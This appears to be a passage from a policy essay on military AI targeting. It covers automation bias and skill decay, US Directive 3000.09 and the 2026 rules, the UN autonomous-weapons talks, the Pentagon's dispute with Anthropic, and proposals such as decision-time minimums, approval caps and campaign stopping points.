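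The cadets learned no new facts between answers, so the advice seems to have changed how they weighed lives. Tossell and colleagues had no group that received no advice, however, so some of the change may have come from asking the same question three times. A program can sway an officer on a moral question, but so can a colleague, and the cadets moved back readily when they heard a case for protecting civilians. An adviser that gives only one side of such a choice is probably more dangerous than one that presents both.

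### What doctors and pilots lose

The best-known evidence of decay comes from Polish hospitals. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that may turn into cancer. Four centres began using software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors used it for only some patients, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations before and after its arrival. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

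That is a large drop for experts in three months, and the software may not be the only cause. Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier and later periods, so the later group could have been healthier. The centres also did roughly 1,400 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with software, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate in examinations with software was about 25 per cent, which was still lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the software arrived. Unless the software was useless, this suggests that patients or workloads had changed too. The study justifies running a randomised trial, but it is only weak evidence that the software made the doctors worse.

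Aviation has a longer history of automation, and its evidence is more specific about which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and reading of instruments were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks. (A larger German study of 126 pilots, published two years later, found that hand flying suffered as well in those with less recent practice.)

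Research on skills in general is consistent with this. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 studies and found that people lost much of their skill after a year without using it, and lost more in mental tasks than physical ones.

The military evidence is thinner. Patriot crews got less training as their system became more automatic, and targeting specialists were scarce before Maven existed. In both cases commanders had decided that they needed less human skill, so the effect of the machine is hard to separate from that of the cuts. The three-month trial with robot assistants is slightly reassuring, because the cadets' first answers, before any advice, followed much the same pattern as those in an earlier study of the same dilemma. But nobody had tested these cadets before the trial, and cadets can become less observant even if their values stay the same.

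### How far this carries over to moral judgement

Part of what Vallor calls moral skill is noticing what matters in a situation, as when a planner spots a playground. The Polish colonoscopy study measured the same kind of ability in doctors looking for growths. If its result holds up, armed forces should expect that analysts who rely on software to find civilian buildings will get worse at spotting them unaided.

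The evidence applies less well to how officers weigh what they have noticed. A laboratory test can show a doctor whether tissue was abnormal, but no comparable test can show an officer whether a proportionality decision was right. The doctors also practised constantly before the software arrived, whereas many officers have never had to decide whether to spare a lawful target. Officers in an army that has been at peace for 20 years may have few such skills to lose. They would be more like medical students who train with the software from the start, whom the Polish study did not include.

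Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, see human judgement as the remedy for software that nobody fully understands. In their example, an identification system marks an unarmed man as a threat, but an operator looks at the video and sees no weapon. They also note that a program may correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss the reasons for leaving him alone. Their remedy depends on the trained judgement that Vallor fears armed forces will stop producing, so it works only if officers get practice. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If they are right, a commander who asks for hundreds of approvals a shift is demanding more judgement than people can supply, even if none of them has lost any skill.

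### A study that could settle the question of decay

To test Vallor's claim properly, researchers would have to follow officers for at least a year. They could randomly assign officers to three groups, one that plans strikes in exercises with software, one that plans them without it, and one that uses the software but regularly works a day without it. All three groups would take the same test without software at the start and end. The researchers should include new officers as well as experienced ones, because failing to learn a skill may matter more than losing it.

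The test would need target files with planted problems, such as a school inside a wall that used to belong to a base, or a lawful target that most experienced officers would spare. A panel of officers and lawyers could agree beforehand on what a careful person should notice in each file. Judges who did not know each officer's group would then score the answers. The files should also include plenty of sound targets, since an officer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. To measure deference in the same study, the researchers could repeat the test with software that is sometimes wrong and sometimes fails to give a needed warning.

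Such a study need not be very large. If officers without software notice 80 per cent of the planted problems and those who have relied on it notice 70 per cent, about 80 officers in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. This assumes that each officer sees ten flawed files and that each officer's answers are moderately correlated. The total of 240 is about the number of cadets in the West Point experiment, though a year of an officer's exercises costs far more than 12 minutes of a cadet's time.

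### Training that has some evidence behind it

The best-supported practice is to let people see the machine fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automatic adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail on rare occasions in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although this did not eliminate the risk. Armed forces could do the same cheaply by planting false targets in exercises. This matters more with an excellent program than with a mediocre one, because its users would otherwise hardly ever see it go wrong.

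Researchers have also tried making people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as making people wait for the advice or ask for it reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. Participants liked the most effective versions least. Talbert's proposal that analysts record their own view before they see the software's confidence score is similar. But the people in the drone simulation had all recorded an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed. Answering first is unlikely to help officers much unless they also have something to check the advice against.

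Evidence from aviation supports regular practice without the machine, at least for the skills that fade. Casner's results suggest that pilots should spend more of that time working out where they are and what has failed than holding the aircraft steady. A targeting cell could do the equivalent by building some target files from the raw intelligence, without the software's ranking. Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to teach virtue, and she may be right, but they can at least teach people to look for signs of civilians, such as a playground.

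Lessons about AI are more popular than the evidence for them justifies. In the nine-country survey that supplied the civilians for the West Point comparison, automation bias was highest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot. A short introductory course could leave officers more trusting of AI than before. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to verify the advice independently. Officers can do that only if their commanders give them time and a second source.

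## Rules and proposals for keeping commanders in control

Training can teach officers to question a machine, but they also need the authority to reject its output and the time to check it. Governments and outside groups have written or proposed rules meant to protect both. Most existing rules cover weapons that attack without a person's approval, but people approved the attacks in Gaza and Minab.

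### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

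The directive does not define "appropriate", but its other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. In 2003 such a display might have warned the Patriot battalion's tactical director that making the launchers ready would also fire them. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them, unless the deputy defence secretary waives the review because of urgent military need.

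According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon works. This is reasonable, because a rule strict enough for a planned strike near a school could leave a ship defenceless against missiles. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for reusing the ambiguous 2012 wording instead of clarifying it. If the right level varies, somebody has to set it for each weapon, and the directive does not require that person to publish a reason.

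The directive defines weapons that need no further human input and sets out how to get them approved. Pentagon officials sometimes make it sound stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### Why the directive barely reaches targeting software

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that produces a list of targets is arguably not a weapon. Even if officials counted it as part of one, it would be semi-autonomous, a category that includes tools that identify possible targets, point them out to operators, rank the selected ones and determine when to fire. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review as long as an operator controls the selection of targets. An American officer who approved a name in 20 seconds, as B. did in Gaza, could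 meet that condition.

An operator's selection can also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one, because the operator selected a formation that no longer exists. Whoever approved the strike in Minab faced a similar problem, but with much older information.

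CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. The directive's rules on testing and displays would then clearly apply to Maven. This change alone would not trigger a senior review, because a person still selects each target. The paper therefore also proposes a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The rewrite of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action as needed. A system might meet that definition even if its supervisor could correct it only after the first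 missile had landed. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon seems not to have published a new directive by early December.

Members of Congress have meanwhile tried to put the standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each selection of a target, and collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Investigators could have used such records to learn what Maven displayed about the school in Minab. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether AI erodes essential military skills, a question close to Vallor's.

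The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would get through Congress. The bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and provided for no inspections. A month later Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

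Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to take people out of the president's nuclear decisions. The law of December 2024 still stands, and the rescission does not show that anyone plans to automate a launch. The Senate committee's bill would go further than the law and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made a week earlier, to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

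A rule about who makes the final decision does not cover the information that person receives. Petrov could compare his satellites' report with ground radars. A president with ten minutes to decide could hardly check a program's account of an attack, especially if the same program had combined the satellite and radar data. Human control would then be much weaker than the rule suggests. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping at least one source of warning independent of that software.

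### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In mid-November of that year, the treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference, with a draft text that *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement.

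Halfway through the UN arms conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. A group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

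The experts' draft also deals with automation bias. A clause on it could help people who supervise weapons that fire automatically, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. But automation bias is at least as much of a problem when people approve a program's recommendations. The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a state could probably sign the treaty and still use a list like Lavender's.

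On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a broader agreement that humans must always control AI. The "Manchester Compact", as he calls it, would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will promote it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Russia and the United States both belong to the G20, so Britain may meet the same resistance there.

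### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has also tried to limit what the military delegates to machines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards in its contract against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows officials to exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

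Anthropic, which had built the model and knew more than most officers about how it failed, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The government held that the law and the chain of command should determine how the military fights, and that a supplier should have no veto. Officials also worried that a company able to alter its software could weaken it during a war. Trump's memorandum says that no company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, or to change it materially without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider this a response to Anthropic.

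The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

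The government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how its forces fight, because it is elected. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law is vague, as it is about how long an officer must spend checking a target. Contracts are also a weak safeguard, because a military that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another. A supplier often can't see how its customer uses the product, as Anthropic found in Iran. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed Maven's target lists anyway, because a person approved each strike. Congress has the authority that Anthropic lacks, and could write limits that apply to every supplier.

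### A five-second minimum

None of the rules so far sets a minimum time for a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must respond without delay.

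The group chose five seconds because people seem to need about three to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friendly forces from enemies. Neither task is much like deciding whether a building is still a naval base. The group calls five seconds a minimum that makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it.

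The proposal best fits the Patriot shot that killed Nathan White in 2003. If the system had shown a warning and waited five seconds for approval, somebody might have stopped the shot. But the crew believed they were facing a ballistic missile, so the exception for urgent defence would almost certainly have applied.

A five-second minimum would hardly matter for planned strikes. One person could spend five seconds on each of the 1,000 targets from the first day in Iran and finish in less than an hour and a half. B.'s 20 seconds were four times the minimum.

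The law would mainly hinder weapons that have lost contact with their operators. The group calls jammed communications the strongest argument for autonomy, because a drone that cannot reach anybody must either act alone or abandon its mission. In a war with constant jamming, commanders might ask for waivers so often that they became routine. They could also describe an attacking weapon as defensive, or show an operator 50 targets in a single five-second window. The law would also need to specify that a weapon may not attack if the operator doesn't respond, since otherwise it could attack once the five seconds had passed.

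### Vetting, caps and stopping points

Compulsory vetting would help more than a timer in planned strikes. If a rule had held the Israeli army to its pre-war standard of two independent sources, every name on Lavender's list would have needed a source that the program had not already used. This would probably have caught some of the cases in which a militant had given his phone to his brother, because a recent sighting could show who was carrying it.

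If finding and checking that source took an hour per name, the target centre's 300 soldiers would have needed about 15 days to get through all 37,000, working eight hours a day on nothing else. Some militants would have moved or fought in the meantime. The rule would also have to define what makes a source independent, because staff could otherwise evade it by counting two reports about the same phone as two sources.

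Another rule could limit how many strikes one person may approve in a shift, much as the law limits how long pilots may fly. This follows from Wood and Rebera's suggestion that judgement is a finite resource. A limit of 40 approvals in 12 hours would allow 18 minutes for each target. Under that limit, Central Command would have needed 25 reviewers for the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran and nine for an average day. That seems manageable for a command of its size, although Shanahan's complaint about the shortage of targeting specialists suggests that good reviewers might be hard to find.

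A cap on approvals prevents one tired officer from approving hundreds of strikes, but it doesn't ensure that the officer uses the time available to review each one. At B.'s pace, an officer would get through 40 names in 13 minutes. A headquarters could also exceed the intended limit by counting a compound with a dozen buildings as one target. Planting a few false targets in each shift would help show whether reviewers were examining the targets.

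Planned stopping points apply to a whole campaign. Kennedy's quarantine had several, but most modern air campaigns have none that the public knows of. One kind would take effect automatically after a credible report that a strike had killed, for example, 50 civilians. The command would suspend strikes on fixed targets with similar files until somebody had checked them for the same mistake. Some people at the Pentagon knew about the school in Minab within hours, so a rule like this could have delayed strikes on other targets with old files that same day. Strikes on moving missile launchers could have continued.

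An enemy might invent a massacre to win a pause, or put civilians beside its bases so that a strike kills them. It would gain less if the pause were short and limited to one kind of target. The attacker might be just as tempted to deny that anything had happened, as Trump did a week after Minab, so the rule should not require an official finding of responsibility before a pause begins.

A stopping point can also be a deadline. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval must generally withdraw them after 60 days. Such a deadline works only if someone other than the person it restrains can enforce it. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration kept bombing Libya beyond the limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

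Units could adopt some of these measures without waiting for legislation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the standards of Australia's allies and offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting. A commander could introduce a cap or a second-source rule as a unit procedure within days, but the next commander could drop it just as quickly.

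### Whether the slower side would lose

An armed force that adopts such rules might lose to one that does not. Trump's memorandum warns that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum delay, but accepts that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has a structural advantage. The French defeat in 1940 gives that view some support, since counter-attacks that waited for written orders came too late.

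A government also cannot easily check whether its rivals have slowed down. Just Security reports that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. An enemy who examined a captured Altius might learn its capabilities, but not the rules on what its operators could let it do.

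However, delay matters more in some decisions than in others. Let *B* again be the value of destroying a real target and *C* the harm of hitting the wrong one. If *e* is the probability that an extra check exposes a mistake, and *l* is the probability that a real target escapes during the check, the check is worth making when *eC* is greater than *lB*. This leaves out some things, such as the effect of many small delays on a campaign, but it shows why one speed limit for every weapon would be a bad idea.

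In missile defence the objection is mostly right. An incoming missile will hit before anyone can finish a careful review, so *l* is close to one and *B* includes the lives of the crew. Directive 3000.09 therefore does not require its senior review for supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Commanders should still test their settings beforehand against airliners and friendly aircraft. A rival that skipped these tests would gain little speed and would probably shoot down more of its own aircraft.

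The objection is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings. The target usually stays where it is, so *l* is small, and even a modest chance of finding a mistake justifies the check. The check need not slow the campaign either, because analysts could do it during the three days air forces normally take to prepare a day's flights. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, 29 people working 12-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each target.

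A moving missile launcher is a harder case because it may fire or disappear within minutes. If it is on an empty desert road, a quick attack risks little. In a village, the same attack might kill a family, and the commander has to decide how much danger to their own side to accept to avoid that. The commander can decide some of this in advance by marking areas where crews may fire at once and others where they must wait for a second look.

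With nuclear weapons, haste is more dangerous than delay, at least for a country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack. Such a country loses little by waiting, while launching on a false alarm would start the war its weapons were meant to deter. This holds even if the enemy has automated its own forces, because the enemy's speed does not make warnings of an attack more reliable. A country with only a few missiles, all in silos the enemy can locate, has more reason to fear delay, but it would do better to hide the missiles than to let a computer make the launch decision faster.

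David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a largely automatic system that the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to order retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker would still have made the final decision. One of the system's engineers argued that it made accidental war less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real.
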